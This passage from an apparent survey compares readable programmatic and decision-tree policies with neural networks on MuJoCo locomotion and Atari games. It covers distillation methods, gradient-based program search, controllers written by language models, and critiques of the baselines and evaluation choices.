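where c is a small constant, 0.1 for HalfCheetah. (Humanoid multiplies the speed by 1.25, and some versions also penalise contact forces.) A HalfCheetah that runs at 10 metres per second with all six torques at 0.8 pays 0.1 × 6 × 0.64 = 0.38 for its effort and earns 9.62 per step, or about 9,600 in an episode.

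The survival bonus can make a poor policy look good. *RN-D* (2026) rescales returns so that a random policy scores 0 and TD3, an improved version of DDPG, scores 1. In Humanoid, these two policies have returns of 120 and 5,165. A Humanoid that stood still for a whole episode would collect about 5,000 in bonuses and score 0.97. Standing still would score 0.31 in Hopper, 0.27 in Ant and 0.25 in Walker2d. A small gap between two policies on Humanoid could therefore mean only that both stay upright. The studies of trees and programs below leave Humanoid out.

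### What well-trained networks score

The usual neural baselines are PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic). PPO learns from fresh experience and then discards it. SAC stores experience and reuses it many times, and it rewards the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random, which encourages exploration. SAC usually needs fewer environment steps than PPO to reach a given return.

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, trained SAC and PPO networks on HalfCheetah-v4 with the default settings of the software library Stable-Baselines3. The 11 SAC networks reached returns of about 10,000 to 17,000 after about 3 million steps. The ten PPO networks levelled off at about 6,000 to 8,000 after about 1.5 million steps.

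The table gives reference points for the other tasks. The PPO column comes from *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026), with ten seeds. The last column gives results for the networks that Qiu and Zhu trained in 2022 as baselines for their programs. They used SAC for every task except Swimmer, where they used TRPO, which limits how much each update can change the policy.

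| Task | Random policy (v4) | TD3 (v4) | PPO, 1 million steps (v5) | SAC or TRPO, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −289 | 10,574 | 4,068 | 14,627 |
| Hopper | 19 | 3,226 | 2,398 | 3,634 |
| Walker2d | 3 | 3,946 | 3,797 | 4,752 |
| Ant | −70 | 3,942 | 1,115 | 5,786 |
| Humanoid | 120 | 5,165 | 671 | – |
| Swimmer | – | – | 54 | 335 |

Returns depend heavily on training time. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) reports a return of 1,401 for SAC on HalfCheetah after 100,000 steps, about a tenth of what SAC reaches after 3 million.

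Results on Swimmer also depend on the discount factor. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) trained its Swimmer expert using PPO without discounting, for 100 million steps, because SAC's usual discounting was ineffective. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its value and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent, which presumably hides the benefit of a good swimming stroke.

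Whether a program scores higher or lower than a neural network can depend on which network is the baseline. One HalfCheetah program described below scores 10,773, which is 3,854 points below the SAC network in the table but would be more than 2,000 points above the best of Hafez and colleagues' PPO networks.

### A matrix of 102 numbers

A very simple policy is enough for some of these tasks. A linear policy multiplies the readings by a fixed matrix to get the torques, with no branches, loops or hidden layers. For HalfCheetah, the matrix has 6 rows and 17 columns, or 102 numbers.

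Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained such policies with a method known as augmented random search. In each round, it draws several random matrices δ of the same shape as M. For each one it runs an episode with M + νδ and another with M − νδ, where ν is a small number, and compares the two returns. It then updates the policy:

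M ← M + (α / bσ) · Σ [R(M + νδ) − R(M − νδ)] · δ

Here R is the return of an episode, α is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the returns. The sum runs over the b matrices that gave the highest returns. If adding δ gives a return of 900 and subtracting it gives 700, M moves towards δ in proportion to the difference of 200. The method also rescales each reading by its running mean and spread, so that readings on larger scales do not dominate.

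These linear policies matched the sample efficiency of the best methods of early 2018 on the MuJoCo locomotion benchmarks, and the search needed at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competing model-free methods. Because the search needed so little computation, Mania and colleagues could run hundreds of seeds per task. Returns varied widely between seeds, so a comparison based on three or five can easily mislead.

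Linear policies have limits, at least with a weaker training signal. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) trained them to imitate demonstrations and got reasonable results on some tasks, but they were not competitive on Ant-v2 or Humanoid-v2 within a reasonable training time. The 2018 result matched the networks of that year, before SAC became a standard baseline.

If a linear policy can also handle a task, a small gap between a program's return and a network's is weak evidence that branches or any other program structure help. A fair study would include a linear policy, trained with the same algorithm and budget, alongside the program and the network.

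### INTERPRETER: trees fitted to SAC

In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) distilled SAC networks into decision trees with a method called INTERPRETER. They took the trained networks from a public collection and ran each experiment three to five times on the version 4 tasks.

INTERPRETER runs ten rounds of DAgger, each with 10,000 steps of experience, and fits a tree with CART after every round. It keeps the tree with the highest return and writes it out as nested if-statements in Python.

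The trees are oblique in a restricted sense, because they can test either a single reading or the difference between two, such as "is reading 5 minus reading 2 below 0.3?". HalfCheetah's 17 readings give 136 pairs of readings to compare. The two readings in a pair always have weights of 1 and −1, so a single test cannot express a weighted sum like the one in the CartPole program from the first section.

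Each leaf of a tree outputs one fixed set of torques. A tree with 64 nodes has at most 32 leaves, so it can output at most 32 different sets, while a network can vary each torque smoothly.

The trees matched their SAC teachers on HalfCheetah and Swimmer and failed to control Hopper and Walker2d. Return generally rose with the number of nodes across the benchmarks that Kohler and colleagues tested, but on Walker2d even 64 nodes were not enough. On simple control tasks such as CartPole, trees with 16 nodes could outperform the networks they copied. (Results for the same method on Atari games come in a later section.)

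HalfCheetah and Swimmer are the two tasks in which a fall cannot end the episode. A HalfCheetah that stumbles after a crude torque can recover and keep earning reward, whereas a Hopper that falls loses all reward from the remaining steps. This may explain the split, although Qiu and Zhu's results, below, are evidence against it.

The small trees that CART fitted failed on Walker2d, but trees of the same size with different tests might do better. CART picks each test greedily, without checking whether a worse first test would allow better ones further down, and it minimises the error in the torques rather than the loss of return.

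### Fifteen kinds of student

Kohler and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, distilling about 5,000 policies for HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer. They compared 15 policy classes: linear policies, ordinary and oblique trees with 4 to 128 nodes, and tiny networks with two hidden layers of 2 to 16 units. The teachers were again SAC networks from the public collection. The students learned from 50,000 or 100,000 steps of experience, and the researchers ran each set-up ten times.

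DAgger worked better than behaviour cloning, but even its students scored lower than their teachers on average. For the final comparison, Kohler and colleagues took the best student of each class on each task and ran it for 100 new episodes. The new episodes matter because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

No policy class had the best combination of return and readability on every task. A small network did best on LunarLander, and a tree did best on Pong. Simpler policies did not always have lower returns, and some compact policies solved HalfCheetah.

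"Solved" is a modest standard here, however. Kohler and colleagues lowered some of the usual thresholds by their own judgement, and set them at 3,000 for HalfCheetah, 2,000 for Hopper and Walker2d, and 300 for Swimmer. They lowered Hopper's from the default of 3,800 because the PPO expert in the public collection scored only 2,200. On the scale from *RN-D*, where TD3 scores 1, the HalfCheetah threshold is only 0.30, against 0.51 for Walker2d and 0.62 for Hopper. A HalfCheetah policy can pass with less than a third of the return that a weak SAC network earned in Hafez and colleagues' experiments.

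### π-PRL: learning the structure by gradient

Qiu and Zhu's method, π-PRL, learns a program from reward alone. Its programs are chains of tests:

`if B₁ then C₁ else if B₂ then C₂ else C₃`

Each test B checks whether a weighted sum of the readings is positive. Each controller C is affine, which means it multiplies the readings by a matrix and adds a constant. A HalfCheetah program with three tests and four controllers contains 486 numbers. A network with two hidden layers of 256 units, the size Qiu and Zhu list for their neural policies, has about 72,000.

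π-PRL blends the branches of each if-statement, as described in the first section, and it treats the length of the chain in a similar way. Wherever the chain could either stop with a controller or continue with another test, π-PRL does both and mixes the results according to adjustable weights.

Suppose the weights for one joint are 0.3 for stopping and 0.7 for adding a test. The controller at the stopping point gives a torque of 0.2. The alternative has a test whose sum is 1, with torques of 0.8 in its first branch and −0.4 in its second. Since σ(1) is 0.73, the torque is

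0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × (0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × (−0.4)) = 0.39

π-PRL alternates between two training steps, both using TRPO. It first freezes the structure weights and adjusts the numbers in the tests and controllers, then freezes those numbers and adjusts the structure weights. When the return stops improving, π-PRL keeps only the more heavily weighted option at each point and trains the remaining program further.

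In the example, π-PRL would keep the version with a test, which would change the torque from 0.39 to 0.48. Qiu and Zhu's programs stay blended at this point. If the test became a true if-statement, the torque would rise again, to 0.80.

### Returns with and without a teacher

On the standard running tasks, Qiu and Zhu compared π-PRL with two kinds of policy trained to imitate a network. One was a program in the same language, also with blended branches, fitted as in NDPS. The other was a decision tree with hard branches. The networks and the π-PRL programs trained for 3 million steps, and the returns are averages over three runs. The last column gives the gap between the network and π-PRL, normalised using the random-policy returns from *RN-D*.

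| Task | Network | Distilled program | Distilled tree | π-PRL program | G | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 14,627 | 3,569 | 2,810 | 10,773 | 3,854 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | 3,634 | 1,646 | 2,995 | 3,535 | 99 | 0.03 |
| Walker2d | 4,752 | 3,672 | 1,714 | 5,178 | −426 | −0.09 |
| Ant | 5,786 | 4,875 | 3,504 | 5,680 | 106 | 0.02 |
| Swimmer | 335 | 335 | 334 | 340 | −5 | – |

The distilled programs and the π-PRL programs are written in the same language, so their returns differ because of how the methods search it. On HalfCheetah, the distilled program trailed the network by 11,058 points. The language contains a program that scores at least 7,204 points more than the distilled one, so imitation accounted for at least 65 per cent of the gap. On Hopper, the share was at least 95 per cent. On Walker2d, the π-PRL program outscored the network, so imitation accounted for more than the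 entire gap.

Qiu and Zhu attribute this to the difference between the two policy classes, since the program that best copies a network's actions may perform poorly even when a quite different program performs well. They also tried PROPEL, which had improved on NDPS in TORCS, but their own implementation did not significantly improve results here.

π-PRL's small gaps on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Swimmer are less informative than they look. Three runs without a reported spread cannot separate 3,535 from 3,634. A chain with no tests is also a linear policy with a constant added, so the language includes policies very like those of Mania and colleagues. The table has no row for such a program, and it is therefore unclear how much the tests contributed. On Swimmer, every method scored between 334 and 340, so the task cannot distinguish between them at all.

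HalfCheetah is the most useful of the five tasks because it has no survival bonus and the methods' returns are far apart. π-PRL reached a return of 10,773 there, well above what PPO networks usually score. This is surprising if π-PRL was trained with TRPO, as in Qiu and Zhu's main experiments. An independent replication with more seeds would be valuable.

Qiu and Zhu's results for distilled trees also differ from INTERPRETER's. INTERPRETER matched its teacher on HalfCheetah and failed on Hopper, whereas Qiu and Zhu's trees earned only 19 per cent of their teacher's return on HalfCheetah but 82 per cent on Hopper. In both studies, trees matched networks on Swimmer and fell far short on Walker2d. Whether HalfCheetah or Hopper suits trees better evidently depends on the details of the experiment. The two studies used different kinds of tree and different teachers, and a slower HalfCheetah teacher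 may be easier to copy.

### DiPRL: making the program discrete during training

π-PRL also loses return in MuJoCo when it extracts a single program, as Hu and colleagues found on DoorKey. Their extraction was stricter than Qiu and Zhu's because it also turned the blended branches into true if-statements.

The penalty in their own method, DiPRL, depends on the entropy of the mixture, which measures how undecided it is:

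H = −Σ p(d) · ln p(d)

where p(d) is the weight on programs of depth d. (In this language only the last part of a chain can grow, so the depth determines the structure.) With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three depths, H is 1.03, and extraction throws away half of the mixture. With weights of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, H is 0.15, and extraction throws away 3 per cent.

DiPRL maximises the return minus a penalty α(H − H*), where H is the entropy and H* is its target. The target is a tenth of the largest possible entropy, or 0.18 for a maximum depth of six. A target of zero can force DiPRL to settle on a structure before it has tried the useful ones. DiPRL raises α while the entropy is above the target and lowers it when the entropy is below.

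Hu and colleagues also derive a bound on the loss. If m is the discarded share of the mixture, the discounted return changes by at most

Δ · m / (1 − γ)

where Δ limits how much the values of the kept and discarded parts can differ. Since m is never larger than H, a low entropy guarantees a small m. But with γ at 0.99 the bound multiplies m by 100, so it can be very loose. It also covers only the choice of structure and leaves out the change from blended to hard branches.

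Hu and colleagues tested DiPRL on goal-reaching tasks from Qiu and Zhu's paper. HalfCheetah jumps three hurdles, a robot arm pushes an object to a target (Pusher2D), and Ant walks to one of three goals in a maze. The table gives mean returns over three seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Policy | HalfCheetah Hurdle | Pusher2D | Ant CrossMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO network | −780 (759) | −87.1 (2.8) | −657 (65) |
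| VIPER tree, from PPO | −1,107 (928) | −87.9 (2.8) | −997 (55) |
| π-PRL, before extraction | 250 (479) | −82.4 (2.8) | 363 (180) |
| π-PRL, after extraction | −849 (627) | −102.7 (0.7) | −506 (105) |
| π-PRL, after further training | −444 (916) | −80.4 (1.5) | −224 (226) |
| DiPRL | 724 (52) | −78.6 (1.6) | 220 (76) |

Extracting a program lowered π-PRL's return by about 1,100 points on the hurdles and 870 in the maze, and further training recovered less than half of either loss. DiPRL's final programs scored higher than π-PRL's on all three tasks. In the maze, DiPRL earned less than the π-PRL mixture but ended closer to the goal, at an average distance of 1.76 compared with 2.79.

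Entropy cannot be the whole explanation, because π-PRL's return still collapsed on the hurdles even though its mixture had already settled on one structure, with a normalised entropy of 0.004. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the hard thresholds, which the entropy penalty does not address. It is unclear why DiPRL's return did not collapse on the same task.

PPO scored 1,504 lower than DiPRL on the hurdles and 877 lower in the maze, but it barely learned these tasks. Its learning rate was 0.001, more than three times the default in Stable-Baselines3. The programs probably had a head start as well. In Qiu and Zhu's original experiments, programs for these tasks could call neural networks already trained to move. Four such networks, each trained for a million steps, made Ant walk in different directions, and the program only had to mix them. One hurdle program was 95 per cent "run forward"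 and 5 per cent "jump", with no conditional tests. When Qiu and Zhu removed these networks and left only affine controllers, the programs ended with 87 per cent of the initial distance to the goal remaining in the maze and 57 per cent on the hurdles.

Qiu and Zhu's fairer baseline was a recurrent network that mixed the same skills. Over ten seeds, the network and the programs performed nearly equally on both Ant tasks. In the maze, the network had 11 per cent of the distance to the goal left and the programs had 10 per cent. The programs got somewhat closer to the goal in Pusher, with 9 per cent left against the network's 16, and much closer on the hurdles, with 3 per cent against 43.

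Hu and colleagues did not run DiPRL on the standard HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d or Ant tasks. The HalfCheetah return of 10,773 therefore comes from a program whose branches are still blended, and neither study reports its return with ordinary if-statements.

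## MuJoCo locomotion with code written by language models

A language model writes the program directly in ordinary Python, so there is no need to extract it from a mixture. Results for such programs on MuJoCo seem to disagree across three 2026 works. On HalfCheetah, Ahmed and colleagues report a return of 3,959, higher than every baseline in their comparison, and a program from Weng's *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026) scored 11,837, in the range of well-trained SAC networks. But Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, found that programs had lower returns than networks on most MuJoCo tasks.

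### Features from a language model, weights from random search

Ahmed and colleagues' method, Code to Control, divides the work between a language model and a numerical search. The controller is

a = clip(W · φ̂(o, t), a_min, a_max)

Here o is the observation and t is the number of steps since the episode began. The language model writes φ, a Python function that turns o and t into a list of numbers called features. The hat means the controller rescales each feature by its running mean and spread. The matrix W turns the features into torques, and clip limits each torque to the permitted range.

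The published HalfCheetah function returns 14 features. Most describe the body, including its pitch, its forward speed, and the sum of the three joint angles in the back leg. One is the product of pitch and forward speed. Two depend only on the time step t: sin(0.3t), which repeats about every 21 steps, and cos(0.15t), which repeats about every 42. HalfCheetah has six motors, so W contains 14 × 6 = 84 numbers.

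The language model, Claude Opus 4.8, receives the names of the readings and 40 recorded steps of random movement with their rewards. Ahmed and colleagues prompt it for many varied features, since augmented random search, the method from the last section, can give a useless one a weight near zero when it fits W to the measured returns. They call the model six times per task and keep the best fitted controller. The model gets no feedback on how well its features worked, so it cannot improve them.

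The table gives median returns over independent runs. The last column is the survival bonus for standing still through a whole episode.

| Task | Code to Control | Better planner with a written simulator | CQL | Planner with the true simulator | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | −69 | −1 | 893 | 0 |
| Swimmer | 321 | −11 | 28 | 318 | 0 |
| Hopper | 1,155 | 57 | 137 | 229 | 1,000 |
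| Walker2d | 1,389 | 32 | 278 | 335 | 1,000 |
| Ant | 1,004 | 448 | 998 | 1,305 | 1,000 |
| Humanoid | 473 | 299 | 393 | 1,861 | 5,000 |
| HumanoidStandup | 127,370 | 29,715 | 51,046 | 138,076 | – |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 15 | 67 | 43 | – |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 9,359 | 100 | 164 | 242 | – |
| Reacher | −9.2 | −7.0 | −11.5 | −6.8 | – |

### Weak baselines

Code to Control has the highest return on six of the ten tasks, but none of the methods it is compared with is a well-trained network. The closest to one is CQL (conservative Q-learning), a neural method that learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying any actions itself. Its results come from *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024), which trained it on ten recordings of at most 100 steps each. CQL therefore had at most 1,000 steps of experience, while the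 SAC networks in the last section had about 3 million.

CQL does far better with more data. Zhang and colleagues report that CQL scored 40.9 on HalfCheetah after training on 10,000 recorded steps, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. CQL's return of −1 in the table would be about 2 or 3 on a similar scale.

The planners GIF-MCTS and WorldCoder have a language model write a Python simulator that predicts what each action will do, then choose actions by trying them out in the simulator. The physics of a jointed body is hard to write from scratch. When Dainese and colleagues ran GIF-MCTS with GPT-4 Turbo, its simulators got only 40 per cent of their predictions right on tasks with continuous actions. Ahmed and colleagues ran both methods with Claude Opus 4.8 and 30 calls per task, and the returns were still poor.

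Even the planner with the true simulator is a weak baseline. On Inverted Pendulum, which gives a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays upright, it drops the pole after about 43 steps. It can simulate any push exactly, so its low return must come from how it searches for pushes. Ahmed and colleagues also suggest that the planning procedure limits its returns.

They did not train SAC or PPO on MuJoCo, although they trained PPO for their Atari comparison. The reference returns from the last section give a rough idea of the missing gap on HalfCheetah:

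| Network | Return | G | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 1 million steps | 4,068 | 109 | 0.03 |
| PPO, after levelling off | 6,000 to 8,000 | 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| SAC, about 3 million steps | 10,000 to 17,000 | 6,000 to 13,000 | 0.59 to 0.75 |

The same program thus earns about the same return as a briefly trained PPO network and far less than any of the SAC networks. Ahmed and colleagues' HalfCheetah runs at 4.25 metres per second, less than half the speed needed for a return of 10,000.

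### Returns without movement

HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no survival bonus, and the controllers do travel in both. The HalfCheetah covers 213 metres in an episode and the Swimmer covers 13. The Swimmer's return of 321 is close to the 335 that Qiu and Zhu's TRPO network achieved.

On the other locomotion tasks, most of the return comes from the reward for surviving. Ahmed and colleagues report that the Hopper moves 1.46 metres in 1,000 steps and the Walker2d 3.12 metres. Survival accounts for 87 per cent of the Hopper's return and 72 per cent of the Walker2d's. The Ant's return is 4 points above what it would earn by standing still, so it probably hardly moves either.

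The Humanoid does worse, ending a typical episode 0.44 metres behind its starting point. Its survival bonus totals 512 at 5 points per step, so it falls over after about 102 steps, roughly a tenth of a full episode. Its return of 473 scores 0.07 on the scale where a random policy scores 0 and TD3 scores 1.

### Random search without the written features

Ahmed and colleagues do not report what return augmented random search gets on the raw readings alone, as Mania and colleagues used it. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the return of 3,959 is due to the language model.

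The written features could even be a handicap, because they combine joints that a linear policy can respond to separately. The published feature function reduces the six joint angles to three sums and differences and the six joint velocities to two sums, so the controller cannot distinguish a fast-moving thigh from a fast-moving shin in the same leg.

In return, the features add clocks, the product of pitch and speed, and a smooth limit on extreme values, all of which a linear policy lacks. The clocks seem to matter little, since the search gave most of the large weights to features of the body's current state. The missing test would be easy to run, since it needs only the same search, with the same number of episodes, on the raw readings.

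### A gait that a coding agent wrote and debugged

Weng gave the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, a much longer job. Codex first tries actions to find out what the commands and readings mean. It then writes a policy, runs complete episodes and logs every trial. It inspects the logs and replays to see why the policy failed, edits the code and runs it again. It also sometimes simplifies the code and checks that the score has not dropped. For Ant, Weng told Codex not to train a neural network, to keep the results reproducible and to keep raising the score.

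Codex began with a rhythmic gait. Each joint has a target angle that rises and falls like a wave, with the left and right legs in opposite phase. A PD controller (a PID controller without the integral term) turns the difference between the target and the actual angle into a torque. In the best version of these rules, the target for a hip has roughly the form

target = b + A₁ sin(p) + A₂ sin(2p + c₂) + A₃ sin(3p + c₃)

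where p is the leg's position in its cycle, and b, A and c are constants. The second and third waves let the joint follow a less regular rhythm than a single sine wave would.

When further tuning stopped helping, Codex added a planner. At every step, the planner takes the torques from the gait and simulates dozens of sequences of small corrections to the next few actions. It then applies the first correction from the best sequence.

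| Ant program | Return | Logged steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythmic gait | 2,292 | 5,000 |
| With heading feedback, retuned | 2,858 | 20,000 |
| With second and third waves | 3,162 | 50,000 |
| With a planner: 6 steps ahead, 32 candidates | 3,636 (one episode) | 62,000 |
| 8 steps ahead, 48 candidates | 3,965 | 67,000 |
| Starting each search from the last plan | 5,165 | 85,000 |
| Faster gait, larger corrections | 5,759 | 95,000 |
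| Final version, gait adapts to speed | 6,146 (one episode) | 106,300 |

The final program averaged 6,006 over five episodes. On HalfCheetah, a similar combination of gait rules and planning averaged 11,837 over five episodes, ranging from 11,735 to 12,041. The narrow range shows that the finished program is consistent, but Weng describes only one development history for each task, so we can't tell how often Codex would arrive at such a program.

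### Planning with a copy of the simulator

The Ant planner runs its trials in MuJoCo, loading a model file for the Ant from EnvPool, the software library that provides the test environment. The program therefore appears to contain a copy of the simulator that produces its score. An ordinary SAC network acts without a simulator, computing its torques from the current readings alone.

On Ant, the program outscored deep reinforcement learning only after planning was added. Qiu and Zhu's SAC network scored 5,786, which is 2,624 more than the best rules without planning (g = 0.45) and 220 less than the final program (g = −0.04). The planner doesn't account for all of that change, because Codex also altered the gait after adding it. Running the final program with the planner switched off would separate the two effects, but Weng gives no score for that. For HalfCheetah, Weng gives no score without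 planning.

Planning with a true simulator does not by itself produce high returns. The planner in Dainese and colleagues' experiments also used one, and it scored 893 on HalfCheetah and 1,305 on Ant. It had to find every torque from scratch, while Weng's planner only has to correct a gait that already works. The two planners differ in other ways too, but the size of the gap in their scores suggests that the programmed gait matters a great deal.

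The logged step counts understate how much simulation the planner uses. To look 8 steps ahead with 48 candidates, it simulates 8 × 48 = 384 steps for each real one. A five-episode evaluation at those settings would take about 1.9 million simulated steps, but only the 5,000 real steps are counted in Weng's log. The SAC network's entire training took 3 million steps.

Weng's final program therefore combines rules with planning, while the SAC network it is compared with has no planning. A fairer test would let the same planner correct the SAC network's torques. The return of the rules alone, 3,162, better shows what a readable policy can do without a simulator. It is still about three times the return of Code to Control on Ant and well above the 1,115 of the PPO networks trained for a million steps.

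### PromptPO

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's method, PromptPO, uses Gemini 3 Pro in a simpler loop. The model receives Python descriptions of the observations, the actions and the reward function, but no information about how the body moves. It first writes a short routine that summarises an episode, for instance by giving the minimum and maximum of important quantities. It then writes ten candidate policies. PromptPO runs each one and sends the policy with the highest return back to the model, along with its statistics. The model comments on that policy in a few sentences, and the next round begins.

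The PromptPO experiments covered six MuJoCo tasks with three seeds each. The baseline on each task was the best of PPO, SAC and TD3, with settings that others had already tuned. This baseline is much stronger than those in the Code to Control study.

PromptPO matched the best network's return on Reacher using far fewer environment steps, and roughly matched it on Swimmer using many more steps. Its returns were lower on Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Inverted Pendulum. The paper shows these returns only as learning curves and doesn't give the numbers needed to calculate the gaps. Across 19 tasks, including some outside MuJoCo, PromptPO matched or beat the best network on 15, losing only on those four MuJoCo tasks.

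For every MuJoCo task, Gemini wrote a proportional controller, which sets each torque in proportion to an error, and then adjusted the controller's constants from round to round. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suspect that language models have difficulty reasoning about joint torques. PromptPO did well on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks in which the policy specifies where the hand should move and lower-level software controls the joints.

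Since the programs are in Python, the gaps in return must come from the search rather than from limits of the language. On Inverted Pendulum, the problem was probably the choice of constants. Code to Control earned the maximum return of 1,000 there with constants fitted by a numerical search, while Gemini had to choose its own.

### Why the results differ

| | Code to Control | Weng | PromptPO |
|---|---|---|---|
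| Language model | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Revisions | none, best of six attempts | open-ended editing and debugging | rounds of ten candidates |
| Who sets the constants | random search | the coding agent, with some parameter searches | the language model |
| Simulator at decision time | no | yes | no |
| Neural baseline | CQL with at most 1,000 steps | typical published returns | best of tuned PPO, SAC and TD3 |
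| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | 11,837 | below the network |
| Ant | 1,004 | 3,162 without planning, 6,006 with it | below the network |

Ahmed and colleagues disagree with Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill mostly because the two studies used different baselines. The programs in Code to Control would also have lost to a tuned SAC network on HalfCheetah and Ant, and probably on Hopper. Both studies found that programs do about as well as networks on Swimmer.

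Weng's results are harder to reconcile with PromptPO's, because even the rules without a planner walked well. One likely reason is that the gait sets target angles and the PD controller computes the torques. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill recommend a similar change, redefining the actions, but Codex made it inside the program.

The amount of revision probably matters as well. On another task, a simulated landing, *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports an average reward of 66.6 for its best method after about 45 calls to a language model and 143.6 after 200 calls, against 214 for PPO. The form of the revisions mattered too, since two other methods scored below 10 after about 45 calls. Codex could also study replays and run its own experiments, while Gemini received only returns and summary statistics.

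None of these studies ran the same method with different language models on MuJoCo, so the effect of the model is unknown. But a stronger model does not remove the difficulty. The source-reading agent of Zhang and colleagues, Codex with GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, had to work from recordings on MuJoCo and could not run its programs. Over nine sets of recordings from HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, the programs averaged 59.9 on the 0-to-100 scale, compared with 80.6 for CQL and 64.8 for plain behaviour cloning with a network.

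Two of the nine datasets account for 70 per cent of the programs' deficit against CQL. They contain mixed experience recorded while Hopper and Walker2d networks were still training. The programs scored 25.5 on the Hopper set, against 95.0 for CQL, and 17.4 on the Walker2d set, against 77.2. On cleaner recordings from good Hopper and Walker2d policies, the programs and CQL scored nearly the same. Some of these programs are also hard to call readable. For one HalfCheetah set, Codex fitted a kernel regression, which predicts torques from the similarity between the current readings and recorded ones.

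The same agent could test its programs in Box2D, a simpler physics engine. It needed about 20,000 environment steps to match the weakest of three PPO runs on LunarLander, while PPO needed 2.1 million. The agent also matched PPO on BipedalWalker, where the policy drives the joints of two legs, but the gap in steps was much smaller, with about 530,000 for the agent and 633,000 for PPO. DreamerV3, a neural method that trains its policy inside a learned model of the task, finished with a higher return than the program.

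## Atari games: programs that see objects, networks that see pixels

In MuJoCo, programs and networks usually receive the same observations. In many Atari comparisons, the program gets a short list of the objects on the screen, while the network gets raw pixels and has to learn to recognise the objects. A difference in score may therefore reflect the difference in observations as much as the form of the policy.

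### Pixels and object lists

The Arcade Learning Environment is software that runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. The full test set has 57 games, and the return is normally the game's own score. Deep reinforcement learning had its breakthrough on these games with DQN, as *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts.

*Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) describes the usual network input as the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels. The network gets several frames because a single one doesn't show which way the ball is moving. It has to learn from the score alone which of the 28,224 brightness values matter.

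OCAtari, a software layer on top of the games, provides a list of objects with their positions, sizes and velocities. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball up against a wall of bricks. The paddle is at x = 99 and y = 189, and the ball is at x = 7 and y = 193, moving 4 pixels left and 4 pixels down per step. Because y is measured down from the top of the screen, the ball has already passed the paddle and the player is about to lose a life. Six more entries describe the rows of bricks.

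An object list can also leave out something important. Kohler and colleagues mention the oxygen gauge in the submarine game Seaquest and the maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man. Without the gauge in its input, a policy cannot surface in response to low oxygen, whether it is a program or a network.

Two other settings affect the difficulty of a game. With frame skipping, each action lasts for several frames, usually four, so the policy makes fewer decisions but has coarser control. With sticky actions, the simulator repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, typically with a probability of 25 per cent. Without this randomness, a policy can score well by replaying a fixed sequence of button presses. Kohler and colleagues used sticky actions, while Nie and colleagues switched them off because this made the search for programs more stable.

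### Scores relative to a human player

A point in Pong is worth far more than a point in Asterix, so researchers convert scores to a common scale, the human-normalised score:

h = (score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Human-normalized scores set random play to 0 and the human reference to 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists commonly used reference scores. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and the professional human player 14.6, so a perfect 21 becomes 1.18. In Breakout, the references are 1.7 and 30.5, so a score of 443 becomes 15.3. A few games like Breakout can dominate the mean over all games, so many papers report the median.

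For a single game, the normalised gap is g = 1 − h(program) / h(network), as long as both scores are normalised with the same reference scores, but these vary between papers. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) gives a human score of 7,536 for Asterix, while the other table gives 8,503.3. The random scores differ too, so an Asterix score of 8,000 is 1.06 on the first scale and 0.94 on the second.

### Trees fitted to PPO networks

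For the Atari part of the INTERPRETER study, Kohler and colleagues trained PPO networks on eight games for 20 million steps each, using OCAtari's object lists. They then distilled the networks into trees, as they had in MuJoCo. Trees with 64 nodes matched or beat their teacher networks on six of the eight games. In Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, even trees with 16 nodes could beat the teacher.

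Oblique tests, which compare two readings, were essential. Trees that could test only one reading at a time never came close to the teachers, however many nodes they had. In Pong, for example, a policy has to compare the paddle's height with the ball's. A single oblique test can do that, but an ordinary tree needs a long series of thresholds to approximate it.

The trees did worst on Tennis, where none matched the network. Kohler and colleagues then fitted one 32-node tree for each side of the net and added a rule that chooses between them by comparing the players' positions. Together, these scored higher than the single 64-node tree. Full trees of that size have 31 nodes each, so the two trees and the extra test form a 63-node tree, and INTERPRETER's trees can express that test. So a better program existed within the 64-node limit, but the fitting algorithm did not find it.

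One of the Pong programs, which scored 15.5, used the opponent's vertical position instead of the ball's in one of its six tests. This shortcut works in the normal game because the two positions are 99.9 per cent correlated. In a modified version, where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, policies that depend on this shortcut lose points. Replacing `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` prevented the drop and left the score in the normal game about the same.

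### Python revised by a language model

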